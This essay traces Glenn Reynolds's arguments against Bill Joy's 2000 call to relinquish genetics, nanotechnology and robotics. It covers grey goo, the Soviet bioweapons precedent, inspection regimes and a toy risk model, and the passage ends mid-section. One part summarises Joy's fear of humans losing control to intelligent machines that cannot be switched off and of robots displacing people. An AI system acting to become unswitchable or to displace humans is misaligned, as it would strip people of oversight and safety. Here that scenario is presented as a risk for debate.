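# Glenn Reynolds's reply to Bill Joy on giving up dangerous technologies

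## What Bill Joy proposed, and who answered him

In April 2000 the American computer scientist Bill Joy published an essay in *Wired* magazine arguing that humanity should give up certain lines of research because they could lead to human extinction. He called this relinquishment, meaning a decision not to develop a technology or pursue the knowledge behind it because it is too dangerous. He applied the term to genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR), the last of which included intelligent machines. Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, was one of several writers who answered him. In four articles and a book between 2000 and 2006, Reynolds argued that giving up such technologies would make the world more dangerous, because the people most worth fearing would keep developing them.

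Joy was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. He had cofounded the computer maker Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist. Before that he had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, and he later helped develop the programming language Java. When the essay went on sale, Markoff (2000) presented him as an unlikely prophet breaking ranks with a habitually optimistic industry. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dates his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him in a hotel bar that people would soon become robots or merge with them. In October 1999 he gave a short version of the essay as a talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which later printed it as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000).

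### Molecular nanotechnology and replicators

Joy and Reynolds used "nanotechnology", one of Joy's three fields, to mean building things atom by atom with molecular machines, which is far more ambitious than the very fine particles, coatings and chip features the word now mostly refers to. Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, first describes how factories work from the top down, casting, sawing or machining a lump of material until the wanted shape remains. Living things work from the bottom up. A fertilised egg grows into a body of some 75 trillion cells because molecular machines inside the cells put huge numbers of atoms and molecules in place at once. Molecular nanotechnology would do the same with artificial machines. Programmable "assemblers" about the size of a bacterium would follow instructions to seize single atoms and press them together until they bonded,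 and they could use materials that would poison a living cell. Reynolds compares biotechnology to training silkworms to weave clothes, and nanotechnology to building a loom.

The physicist Richard Feynman raised the possibility in a talk in 1959, and K. Eric Drexler made it famous in the 1980s with his book *Engines of Creation*. Drexler also started the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit meant to prepare society for the technology. By the early 1990s, researchers at IBM had pushed xenon atoms into the shape of the company's logo. Nobody had built an assembler, and in 2003 Reynolds still described the field as barely existing.

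A replicator is a device that can copy itself. Reynolds points out that an assembler need not be a replicator, but the grander promises, such as growing an airliner from the mechanical equivalent of a fertilised egg, suggest machines that multiply. Drexler himself warned that tough artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything might outcompete real bacteria and reduce the living world to dust within days. Nanotechnologists called this scenario grey goo, and Joy thought a simple laboratory accident could set it off. Reynolds, relying on a study by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, replied that grey goo would be close to impossible to create by accident and quite difficult to create on purpose.

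Some scientists doubted that nanomachines were a real danger. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom the Foresight Institute quoted in its news pages in autumn 2000, likened the fear of escaped nanomachines to worrying about the side effects of time travel. Joy had once had doubts too, after physicists persuaded him that nanotechnology might never work. He changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit elements, had become practical. Joy reasoned that this would attract heavy investment to the whole field and that the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years. Molecular circuits were a long way from molecular factories, and no one had built an assembler when the twenty years ended, but nanotechnology was only part of Joy's argument.

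### Joy's argument

Joy's argument begins with self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered organism or a self-copying machine can go on multiplying after its maker has lost interest or died. Joy knew runaway copying from computer networks, where at worst it disables a machine or the network. Outside computers, the damage would be physical. In *An Interview with Bill Joy*, he compared such a device, in conversation with Walker, to influenza, which takes over part of the body to make more of itself. With self-replication, the harm a person can do is no longer in proportion to that person's intentions or resources.

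Joy's next premise was that far more people could get hold of this power. A nuclear weapon required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes tended to be large undertakings. The GNR technologies, Joy thought, would require little besides knowledge, and he coined the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" for the danger. He expected access to become easier still as each field turned into a branch of computing, so that a biologist who needed a laboratory in 2000 would eventually design organisms on a screen. Governments had developed the earlier weapons in their own laboratories, but companies were developing these technologies for profit, so the knowledge would spread through ordinary business. The Christian Science Monitor's *Our changing face* (2000) reports his most vivid image for this, from a conference in Maine that October.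 He said it would be like giving everyone on a plane a button that could crash it. If one person in ten million would press the button, the world would be fairly safe with a few hundred buttons but not with a billion.

He told Walker that he worried more about a normal business venture with an unforeseen disastrous result, which is harder to police, than about a film villain.

Besides the harm people might do with these technologies, deliberately or by accident, Joy feared losing control of the technology itself. Here he drew on two writers he found disturbing. One was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called him criminally insane but saw some merit in a passage that Kurzweil had quoted from Kaczynski's manifesto. In it, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines make better ones, until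 the systems that keep society running are too complicated for people to manage unaided and switching them off would amount to suicide. If a small elite does keep control of the machines, the rest of humanity becomes superfluous. The other writer, the roboticist Hans Moravec, expected robot industries to compete for matter, energy and space, driving up prices until human beings could no longer afford to live.

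Joy estimated that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought would be enough for an intelligent robot. He thought a robot that could copy itself would be only a small step further. He had no proof that such machines would turn out badly, but he had spent his career trying to make software reliable, with limited success by his own account, and was convinced that engineers overrate their ability to design things.

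Joy then considered ways to escape the danger. Leaving Earth, he argued, would abandon most of its people, and the danger might travel with those who left. He discussed defences, which he called shields, at greater length. Drexler had proposed an active shield, a kind of immune system for the biosphere made of nanomachines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy answered that immune systems sometimes attack the body they protect, and that nothing could prevent this one from attacking the biosphere. He wrote that shields against engineered organisms and robots faced similar difficulties. These shields would come too late, and developing them would have side effects at least as dangerous as the original threat. He also told Walker that a defender against viruses has to stop every one, including those nobody has seen yet.

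Joy's conclusion depends heavily on this step, but he supports it less than any other. He gives a reason to distrust one nanotechnological shield, then extends the verdict to the other two fields in a couple of sentences. That verdict fits some defences badly. A vaccine is usually less dangerous than the disease, and it can be well short of perfect and still end a contagion, which dies out once each case causes fewer than one new case on average.

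Joy had ruled out escape and defence, which left relinquishment. He was encouraged by the American decision to abandon biological weapons and by the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the treaty that banned them. He thought enforcement would take a verification system like the one for biological weapons, but on a scale never tried before and covering computer networks as well as physical sites. (The treaty itself has no inspectors.) Companies would need new protection for their intellectual property before they allowed inspections, and he expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom. Scientists would have to adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath, refuse to work on weapons of mass destruction, and report colleagues who did such work, even if they suffered greatly for it.

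Joy conceded that verification gets harder the more the forbidden work resembles permitted work, and that GNR research does not divide neatly into military and commercial parts. He still called the problem difficult but not unsolvable. His second premise makes that hard to believe, because an inspector has very little to look for if a small group with ordinary equipment can build something catastrophic. He also did not list the research that should stop.

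### Joy's later statements

Over the next three years Joy gave differing accounts of what he wanted. In May 2000 he took part in a Foresight Institute session on draft safety guidelines for nanotechnology. He suggested there that developers should have to carry insurance, according to the history of the guidelines appended to *Environmental Regulation of Nanotechnology* (Reynolds, 2001). That proposal presupposes an industry to regulate. In October, at the conference in Maine where he used the image of the plane, he went further, complaining that some people had misread him as wanting a ban on some types of research. He said he was simply calling for a return to common sense, according to a *Wired News* report relayed by the Foresight Institute in *Bill Joy advocates common sense, not banning research*. His complaint is hard to reconcile with the essay, where he had written that "certain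 knowledge is too dangerous and is best forgone".

By February 2001 Joy had returned to something like his first position. At a forum at Grace Cathedral in San Francisco, he suggested that science should perhaps stop manipulating genes even if gene therapy might save a child with incurable cancer, and said he could imagine letting someone suffer "to protect the group". He again proposed an oath for scientists. He also wanted companies to enter the risk of catastrophe in their accounts, and he wanted limits on free speech to keep dangerous technical knowledge from spreading. The roboticist Manuela Veloso, who was on the panel, told him, "You shut Sun and I will close my laboratory." Richard Scheinin covered the forum for the *San Jose Mercury News*, in an article that Billings (2001) copied in full to a mailing list.

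Reynolds noticed the wavering and recorded both the October and the February reports in a footnote to his 2003 article. Later that year Joy, who had just left Sun, stood by everything he had written in an interview with Reiss (2003), *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*. But when Reiss suggested he was asking for restrictions like those of the war on terrorism, Joy said he did not want the government to do it and that scientists had to police themselves. He had also drafted two books on the subject. The second was to contain his prescriptions, but he was holding it back because he was not satisfied with them.

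Joy's view of the danger hardly changed in those years, but he could not settle who should enforce the remedy. Reynolds pressed on that point, arguing that voluntary relinquishment would have to become prohibition, enforced by law.

### Reynolds and his replies

Many critics responded to the essay. Kurzweil (2000) argued in *Promise and Peril* that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Virginia Postrel replied in *Reason* magazine. Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, objected that people still cannot say whether cars have been good for society on balance, so they cannot decide in advance which inventions to give up.

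Reynolds had worked on the subject longer than most of them. He had published an article on the legal problems of nanotechnology with Frederick Fiedler in 1994, and by 2000 he sat on the board of the Foresight Institute, which described him as a director in 2006. He was thus committed to a technology that Joy proposed giving up. This does not count against his reasoning, but it helps to explain why he wrote at length about nanotechnology and only briefly about intelligent machines, which he put outside the scope of his 2001 article with a sceptical remark.

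He had also taken part in a workshop that considered relinquishment before Joy wrote about it. From 19 to 21 February 1999, he and eleven others, including Drexler, met in Monterey, California, to draft guidelines for the safe development of molecular nanotechnology. According to Reynolds, they agreed that renouncing the technology was impossible even if it were desirable. They were still debating whether their draft was ready for wide publication when Joy's essay appeared, fourteen months after the meeting. The institute published the first public version that June, with the press release *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000).

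Reynolds's first reply to Joy appeared on the website IntellectualCapital.com at about the same time. In the passage that the Foresight Institute reproduced in *Dangers of Nanotech "Relinquishment"*, he suggested that the world's problem might be too little technology. He also suggested that Joy's limits could lengthen the "window of vulnerability", the period when attackers can use a technology but defences against it do not yet exist.

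The second reply, *Wait a Nano-Second…* (Reynolds and Kopel, 2000), appeared in *National Review Online* on 5 July 2000. Reynolds wrote it with Dave Kopel, who worked at the Independence Institute, a think tank. It uses the history of biological weapons, Joy's favourite precedent, to argue against him. The piece is combative and includes a jibe about Sun's chief executive and antitrust law. Reynolds said through the Foresight Institute's notice *Nanowar* that the antitrust remark was not his.

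His academic articles are calmer. His 2001 article in the *Environmental Law Reporter* weighs the environmental risks and benefits of nanotechnology and reprints the Foresight guidelines. His 2003 article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, which grew out of a 2002 paper for the Pacific Research Institute, contains his most systematic answer to Joy. It compares three policies: prohibition, confinement to military research, and modest regulation with a strong civilian programme. In it, Reynolds concedes that the fears behind calls for prohibition "do have some rational basis".

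Reynolds's book *An Army of Davids*, published in March 2006, is about how markets and technology strengthen ordinary people against large institutions. The Foresight Institute's *New Reynolds' book covers nanotech & power* pointed its readers to the ninth chapter, "Empowering the Really Little Guys", which is on nanotechnology. In that chapter, Reynolds argues against moratoria on research without mentioning Joy by name.

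## Reynolds's case that a ban would help those who break it

### The premise about abuse

Reynolds's argument against prohibition depends on his view, stated in 2003, that the real problem with nanotechnology is "not accident, but abuse". He thought engineers could prevent most accidents by design, for instance by making replicators depend on substances not found in nature, so that any that escaped could not multiply. But a determined attacker would find a way round such safeguards.

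A ban affects accidents and attacks differently. Suppose every laboratory working on replicators carries a small risk of a leak. A law that closes nine in ten of them removes roughly nine-tenths of the total risk, even if the rest carry on in secret. The law may do nothing about attacks, because the laboratories that obey it were never going to attack anyone. Joy feared a business accident more than a villain, so he had a reason to want even a ban that some laboratories would break, and Reynolds's argument does not address that reason.

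In biology the two dangers overlap. Chyba, in *Biotechnology and the Challenge to Arms Control*, describes how Australian researchers spliced a gene into mousepox and unexpectedly made it deadly even to vaccinated mice. They meant no harm, but their result suggested how someone could make other viruses more lethal. Weapons programmes also have accidents. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, smallpox virus drifted from a Soviet open-air weapons test to a passing research ship in the early 1970s and caused a fatal outbreak in the ship's home port.

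### The Soviet precedent

Reynolds and Kopel took their main evidence from *The Biology of Doom*, a 1999 history of the American germ-weapons programme by Ed Regis. Before the Biological Weapons Convention, they wrote, the American and Soviet programmes ran roughly in parallel, and neither government made its programme a high priority. Once both countries had agreed to a ban and the Americans seemed likely to obey it, the Soviet Union could gain a decisive advantage by cheating. It therefore created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation for developing biological weapons, enlarged its stocks of anthrax and tularaemia, and turned smallpox into a weapon. Quite a few smaller countries, most of them signatories, also increased their efforts.

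Reynolds and Kopel expected a ban on nanotechnology to have the same result. Outlaws, especially terrorists, would have an extra incentive to develop it, and they could do so on small budgets in places that are hard to find.

If most people obey a ban, the reward for breaking it rises, so the ban could lead to dangerous research that nobody would otherwise have done. This goes further than the familiar point that criminals ignore laws.

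### Four problems with prohibition

Reynolds's case in the 2003 article does not depend on the Soviet example. He points out that Drexler had already tried relinquishment privately, by keeping quiet when he first saw what nanotechnology might do. Drexler gave this up when he realised that other people could have the same idea, as Feynman already had. By 2003 the basic ideas were widely known, so a ban would have to stop research and development rather than discussion. Reynolds thought such a ban would face four insuperable problems.

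The problem of definition arises because nanotechnology has no clear boundary. Researchers looking for grants had stretched the word to cover molecular electronics and even the fine photolithography used to make chips. A ban only on building assemblers would allow a great deal of work that someone could readily turn into an assembler, and the last stages would merely be done in secret. A broader ban would cover chip manufacturing and much of biotechnology. The Biological Weapons Convention avoids this difficulty by forbidding work according to its purpose, so the same microbe is lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in a bomb. But inspectors then have to judge intentions, which makes the problem of concealment worse.

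Inspectors can look for the large enrichment plants that nuclear weapons need and the unusual ingredients that chemical weapons need. The main tools of nanotechnology research in 2003 were computers and two kinds of microscope that can image or move single atoms. These microscopes were inexpensive, and laboratories often built their own. Reynolds concluded that a ban could work only if governments kept a wide range of electronics and biotechnology under close surveillance. He granted that telltale equipment would appear as the field matured, but thought it would then be too late for a ban to be credible. He does not show that it would be too late. A laboratory with a homemade microscope is still far from being able to build a replicator, and if the telltale equipment appears before the dangerous device, inspectors still have time to act.

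The third problem is bureaucracy, because officials would demand to approve any research close to the banned kind. Honest scientists would wait for permission, while those breaking the ban would carry on without applying.

Reynolds thought the most serious problem was that a ban would have to be perfect. It "must be both universal and perfect to be any good", he wrote. A ban that stopped 99.999% of research but missed a few projects sponsored by rogue states would do about as much harm as no ban at all, and bring no benefits. It would in fact make things worse, because even a few such states would have a monopoly on a powerful technology, while everyone who obeyed the ban would lack the means to build countermeasures.

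### Did the treaty cause the Soviet expansion?

Later accounts by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas contradict Reynolds and Kopel on the order of events. Leitenberg and Zilinskas spent more than a decade on a history of the Soviet programme, published in 2012, and interviewed many of the scientists who had worked in it. Leitenberg (2014) writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Central Committee approved the expansion at the end of 1971, before the treaty opened for signature in April 1972. Zilinskas dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. He also lists smallpox among the weapons of the older programme, which had begun in the 1920s.

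The dates do not settle the matter, because Soviet leaders were negotiating the treaty in 1971 and could anticipate it. Their motives are better evidence. The original documents remain secret, so Zilinskas had to reconstruct the decision from interviews, memoirs and studies of Soviet military planning. He agrees with Reynolds and Kopel that the programme was stagnant in the late 1960s, when the military command considered closing it. He attributes its revival largely to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader. Ovchinnikov saw that Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West and that the surest way to get money for genetic engineering was to promise weapons. His military ally, General Yefim Smirnov, had long advocated germ warfare. The armed forces habitually copied new Western technology and wanted weapons for a possible war with China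 as well as with the United States. A large civilian biotechnology industry offered cover for the programme.

Many of those involved also did not believe that the Americans had stopped. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, but the KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the American work continued in secret. American intelligence had encouraged this belief through a double agent, who passed the Soviets false reports of a continuing covert programme for some time after Nixon's announcement. Officials in Washington found out and ended the operation in mid-1971. The 2012 history suggested that this false belief may have led to the huge growth in Soviet anthrax production, as Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reported. Leitenberg concluded two years later that the double agent's reports had not affected the decision to violate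 the treaty. If the belief did matter, it counts against Reynolds and Kopel, since leaders who thought the Americans were cheating were not exploiting American honesty.

One part of Zilinskas's account does support them. He thinks Soviet planners hoped to gain superiority from weapons that their adversaries did not know about and so could not defend against. A treaty without inspectors made that secrecy easier by letting Moscow appear to comply. Still, the 2000 article claims more than the evidence supports. The treaty failed to stop the expansion and helped to hide it, but probably did not cause it.

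Britain's draft of the treaty included on-site verification and a ban on research, but the Americans and Soviets removed both, Leitenberg says. The Soviet programme then grew to 40 or 50 facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Its plants could start making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. The West got decisive evidence of the programme only in October 1989, when the director of one of the institutes defected to Britain. Inspectors with real powers might well have found some of the plants earlier. Chyba says more generally that inspections can be valuable against large production programmes even if they are useless against small laboratories.

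But the Soviet Union would probably not have accepted such inspectors. In 1992 Russia promised Britain and the United States access to its military laboratories. Its negotiators drew out the talks until they ended in 1996, and the laboratories stayed closed. The Soviet case therefore provides little evidence about how a verified ban would work, but a good deal of evidence that one is hard to get.

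### Joy's reading of the same history

Joy and Reynolds drew opposite lessons partly because they focused on different events. Joy chiefly admired Nixon's decision of 1969, which he called a "shining example of relinquishment" because the United States acted alone and set no conditions. He explained that biological weapons take enormous effort to create but are then easy to copy, so America would have been arming rogue nations and terrorists by developing them. He treated the treaty as embodying this decision. In that discussion he did not mention the Soviet violation, although the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, had admitted it in 1992. The omission is serious because Joy was arguing for extending the same approach to whole industries.

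But the Soviet record supports Joy's point about copying. Leitenberg found that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the American programme before 1969. Soviet scientists had learned from two books by Theodor Rosebury, a leading figure in the wartime American effort, and apparently copied small bombs described in carelessly published Pentagon reports. The genetic engineering that Ovchinnikov promoted came from Western laboratories. Reynolds's argument from perfection depends on a few underground projects doing as well after open research had stopped, but the Soviet programme, the largest of its kind, relied heavily on open research.

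To stop the Soviet biological weapons programme from getting ideas from their research, Western governments would have had to give up genetic engineering, including the human insulin and hepatitis B vaccine made with it. Nixon gave up nothing comparable when he renounced biological weapons. The United States kept its nuclear arsenal, and its defence planners had reason to discourage cheap weapons that poorer states might use to offset it. Because the renunciation suited the United States, it is a weak precedent for abandoning technologies that companies and patients want.

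Regis called Nixon's decision one of the grandest failures in recent political history. The arms-control specialist Jonathan Tucker found this too harsh in *Biological warfare*, his review of Regis's book in Issues in Science and Technology. He thought many more states would probably have sought biological weapons if the United States had not made them illegitimate. Reynolds and Kopel count the countries that cheated, but the countries Tucker has in mind, which never started, are much harder to count.

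### The claim that the weapons were never used

Reynolds and Kopel end their 2000 article hopefully, saying that "all those dreadful weapons were never used" and crediting political and cultural restraint, an explanation they attribute to Regis. If the claim covers biological weapons in general, it is false. In 1940 Japanese aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas on Chinese towns and villages and caused outbreaks, as Tucker recounts from Regis's book. By 2003 Reynolds made the claim more carefully, saying that many nations had held such weapons for decades without putting them to "significant military use".

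The explanation is also closer to Tucker's view than to Regis's, at least as Tucker reports it. Regis thought armies had left biological weapons alone because they were "exceedingly poor weapons", silent and slow, without the visible force that makes an enemy surrender. He rejected the idea that people find them uniquely repugnant, while Tucker thought moral revulsion had played a key role.

If restraint did keep these weapons out of use, that supports Joy, who was asking for an ethical code among scientists and a habit of giving up dangerous technologies. Public renunciation is one way to strengthen a taboo. But even if a taboo discouraged the weapons' use, it did not prevent their development. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them. A taboo also doesn't restrain everyone. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to attack Tokyo with anthrax in 1993 and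 failed because it lacked the skill.

### Kopel and Reynolds against inspections

In the 1990s governments negotiated a protocol to give the Biological Weapons Convention some means of enforcement, and in 2001 the Bush administration rejected it. Kopel and Reynolds (2001), in *Another Bad Treaty*, welcomed the decision. They argued that inspections would not catch determined violators, since a far more intrusive system had failed to stop Saddam Hussein in Iraq, and even inside the United States the police could not close enough illegal drug laboratories to cut off the supply. They also argued that honest companies would have to admit foreign inspectors who might steal their trade secrets, and that searches without proper warrants would violate the Constitution.

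Supporters of the protocol said that an imperfect agreement was better than none. Kopel and Reynolds replied, using an image from the legal scholar Arthur Leff, that a man stuck on a barren island does not improve his position by swimming halfway to a lush one. They urged the United States to leave the Convention.

It is awkward to cite the Convention as proof that bans fail while opposing the inspections it lacked. The two positions are compatible if inspections never work, but the Soviet case can't show that, because nobody inspected the Soviet Union. In using Leff's image, Kopel and Reynolds also assume what they needed to prove, that a partial ban is worse than none. Half a swim is worse than none because the swimmer drowns, but a partial ban could still do some good, as a lock does if it stops most burglars.

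### When a leaky ban is worse than none

Without a ban, an attack has a chance *p* of happening and would do harm *h* if defences exist. Under a ban, the chance is *q* and the harm is *H*, which is larger than *h* because law-abiding countries have not developed defences. Expected harm is the chance times the harm, so the ban is worse only if *qH* is greater than *ph*.

If *p* is 10%, *h* is 40 and *H* is 100 (invented numbers), the expected harm without a ban is 4, and the ban is worse only if *q* is above 4%.

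| Chance of attack under the ban | Expected harm | Compared with no ban |
|---|---|---|
| 15%, because the ban tempts new attackers | 15 | Worse |
| 10%, because attackers ignore it | 10 | Worse |
| 4% | 4 | The same |
| 2% | 2 | Better |

On these figures, a ban that misses a fifth of the danger still halves the expected harm. We can infer little about *q* from Reynolds's figure of 99.999%, which is the share of research stopped. The chance of attack has not fallen at all if everyone who would mount one is in the remaining 0.001%, but it may have fallen a great deal if attackers need suppliers, trained staff and other people's published results.

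The result depends heavily on how well defences work. If they could cut the harm to 1, a ban would have to bring the chance of attack below 0.1% to be worthwhile, and Reynolds's demand for near perfection would be about right. If they could cut it only to 90, a ban would only have to bring the chance below 9%. Joy expected defences to fail, so for him almost any reduction in the chance of attack was worthwhile. Accidents strengthen his case further, because a ban that prevents them can be worthwhile even if it stops fewer attacks. The loss of cures and other benefits counts against a ban.

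The gap between *h* and *H* also depends on what the ban covers. The Biological Weapons Convention permits defensive research, and the United States continued it after destroying its weapons. Soviet cheating therefore did not leave Americans unable to develop vaccines and drugs. Reynolds's warning about a helpless civilised world applies to a ban on a whole field of research, which is closer to what Joy proposed.

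### Hughes's alternative of global regulation

James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, looked for a way to keep defensive research while making attacks less likely. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007), he accepted Joy's account of the danger but rejected his remedy. He argued that governments would never ban technologies with so many good uses, and that a ban would stop the research needed to defend against rogue states and natural epidemics. He also thought scientists and individual nations could not be left to regulate themselves, so he wanted international agencies that could inspect laboratories and back their findings with sanctions or, as a last resort, military force.

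Hughes discussed several specific measures. The Harvard biologist George Church had proposed that machines for making DNA carry electronic locators, be designed not to make dangerous pathogens, and go only to approved laboratories. Robert Freitas had suggested that satellites be used to detect the heat from runaway nanomachines. Hughes also favoured official review of some research before publication. Joy and Kurzweil had agreed on that point in 2005, when they jointly condemned the online publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Withholding one genome is a much smaller step than relinquishing a field of research, and it is far easier to define.

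Regulation of this kind largely avoids the problem of perfection, because researchers who obey the rules keep working and a cheat who slips through does not gain a monopoly. But Hughes conceded that small nanotechnology and biology laboratories would be much harder for inspectors to detect than a nuclear weapons plant. He also had little evidence that governments would cooperate. He overstated American resistance by writing that the United States had withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, when it had only rejected the protocol. But he was right that Washington and Moscow had refused "anytime, anywhere" inspections even of their nuclear sites. He admitted that his agencies might sound as quixotic as Joy's relinquishment.

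## Reynolds's alternative: faster defences and widely spread technology

Reynolds also wanted regulation, but far less than Hughes did. He wrote in December 2001 that the best defence against the abuse of nanotechnology was a combination of reasonable rules, governments willing to police abuses, and a world order that discouraged them. He thought there were at least a couple of decades to arrange this, according to the Foresight Institute's *Finding a rational approach to nanotech opportunities and dangers*. In other writings he argued more broadly that research should move fast so that defences arrive soon, and that the technology is safer in many hands than in a few. A reader can accept either claim without the other, and the second is hard to reconcile with the rules he helped to write.

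### The window of vulnerability

Reynolds made the argument about speed in only a few sentences of his first reply to Joy, which the Foresight Institute reproduced. He conceded that dangerous uses of nanotechnology might have the advantage early on, but thought people could probably contain them once the technology matured. He argued that limits on research could delay defences and so lengthen the window of vulnerability in between.

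Reynolds took his example from biology. In 2002 the virologist Eckard Wimmer and his colleagues announced that they had built a working poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. Reynolds expected cures to become as easy to make as viruses within "another decade or two", but making viruses was already getting faster. By late 2003 another team had assembled a virus that infects only bacteria, and Reynolds quoted Wimmer's remark that the new method could produce HIV in two weeks. Reynolds thought this danger was perhaps more immediate than any from nanotechnology.

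The two decades have now passed, and the forecast has come true for designing some vaccines but not for testing and manufacturing them. Chinese scientists released the genome of the virus behind COVID-19 in January 2020. Moderna settled on a vaccine design within days, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. Regulators authorised the first vaccines of this type in December, in record time, but by then about 1.5 million people were known to have died. Trials and manufacturing caused most of the delay, and neither would slow an attacker using a contagious virus, because the attacker needs no trials and the virus copies itself.

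Other viruses have been harder to vaccinate against. When American regulators approved a twice-yearly injection to prevent HIV infection in June 2025, there was still no vaccine, more than forty years after scientists had identified the virus. Meanwhile, designing viruses has become easier. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that an AI model had written complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of them worked. This advance could help defenders as well as attackers, because such viruses may help to treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

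Defence also depends on continued funding, and it can be set back even without limits on dangerous research. In August 2025 the American health department cancelled 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that had been developed so quickly in 2020.

In a later column, Reynolds discussed a magazine report on biological terrorism and remarked that somebody had tried to weaponise every technological revolution. The Foresight Institute's *Biowarfare & Bioterror* drew a lesson from this for nanotechnologists. Effective biodefence seemed at least a decade away even with a crash programme, so they should design their own defences well in advance and build them as soon as the tools allowed. This proposal is narrower than speeding up everything, because it applies only to defence.

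### What a slowdown does to the window

Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack becomes possible in year 5 and a defence in year 15, and that each year in between carries a 2% chance of a catastrophic attack. The total risk then depends heavily on whether a slowdown delays research on the attack or on the defence.

| Policy | Window | Length in years | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
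| No change | Years 5 to 15 | 10 | 18% |
| All research at half speed | Years 10 to 30 | 20 | 33% |
| All research at double speed | Years 2.5 to 7.5 | 5 | 10% |
| Only attack-related research at half speed | Years 10 to 15 | 5 | 10% |
| Only defensive research at double speed | Years 5 to 7.5 | 2.5 | 5% |
| Lawful research at half speed, attackers unaffected | Years 5 to 30 | 25 | 40% |

Reynolds is right that a general slowdown lengthens the period of exposure, but it also delays the start of that period. In the first 15 years, the slower world is exposed for five years and the faster one for ten. People who care mainly about the near future, or who expect to use the delay to negotiate a treaty, therefore have a reason to prefer the slowdown.

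The last row shows the outcome Reynolds feared most, a ban that hampers only the law-abiding. This case probably overstates the danger. Attackers borrow from open research, as the Soviet weapons scientists did, so they would slow down too if that research did.

Doubling the speed of everything lowers the chance of an attack in the table only because the yearly risk stays at 2%. If police, hospitals and governments had less time to prepare and the yearly risk rose to 4%, the chance of an attack would be back at 18%. Speeding up defence alone would not raise the yearly risk in this way.

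Reynolds's argument assumes that a defence eventually arrives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), also describes vulnerabilities that open and close, but he points out that some may never close. There may never be adequate protection against nuclear explosions, for example, and where no defence is possible, faster research only makes the danger arrive sooner.

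Bostrom thinks giving up technology in general is hopeless and would itself be a catastrophe. He recommends "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. Even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, they can still influence the order. He would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power isn't worth making bombs easier to build, and he would promote better monitoring of disease outbreaks.

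Those are easy cases. Reynolds gave a good example of a hard one in his Fox News column *Nanotechnology Research Must Be Supported*. During the dispute over genetic engineering in the 1970s, the scientists Freeman Dyson and Matthew Meselson said that the biggest risk lay in not doing the research. Meselson thought the world would need its tools for "forthcoming catastrophes". Reynolds observes that without those tools scientists could not have identified the virus that causes AIDS. Nobody had heard of AIDS when Meselson spoke, so nobody in 1976 could have listed HIV research as defensive work to protect. The more a field consists of general tools like these, the harder it is to slow work on attacks without slowing work on defences, and the closer Bostrom's policy comes to the general slowdown that Reynolds opposed.

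### The neighbourhood and the Roman legion

In *An Army of Davids*, Reynolds argues for diffusion, the spread of a capability to many people. He imagines an ordinary neighbourhood whose residents own enough guns and cars to defeat a Roman legion. Yet they threaten nobody, because their neighbours are just as well equipped and people with comfortable lives have little to gain from a rampage.

He expected the same of nanotechnology. In the passage quoted by the Foresight Institute, he predicts that individuals and small groups will have powers that once belonged only to states, and grants that some will use them badly. He still thinks a world full of nanotechnology would be less threatening than one where a government keeps it to itself. He argues that such a world would be rich, which helps reduce bad behaviour, and that power would be so widely spread that no single group or government could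 do as much harm by abusing it.

Reynolds set out his objections to a government monopoly in his 2003 article. He argued that civilian technologies tend to be more reliable than military ones because many more people use them and find the faults in the open. If the Pentagon controlled a technology that could cure cancer and old age, it would either withhold the cures or be able to offer them to its political supporters. Secrecy also has absurd effects. Under the Atomic Energy Act, which treated some ideas as classified from the moment anyone had them, a small company with no government contracts applied for a patent and learned that its executives could not lawfully see their own invention without a security clearance. Reynolds conceded that military secrecy would leave a country less exposed than a complete ban, since the country would still have the technology.

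These are good reasons to distrust a monopoly, but they do not show that everyone should have the technology, because there are many ways to spread ownership without extending it to everyone.

The legion comparison also assumes that people can survive a first attack and respond to it, which may not be true with weapons other than guns. A resident who turns murderous with a gun can kill a few dozen people at worst before somebody stops him. If every household had a nuclear bomb instead, the neighbours would still be equally armed but much less safe.

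### Computer viruses and real ones

Reynolds borrowed an analogy from Kurzweil to show that defenders can keep up. When computer viruses first appeared, people feared that the viruses would become sophisticated enough to destroy the networks they infected. Instead, antivirus programs and the people who update them came to act as a kind of immune system. Kurzweil estimated the damage from viruses at less than 0.1% of the benefit people got from computers and networks.

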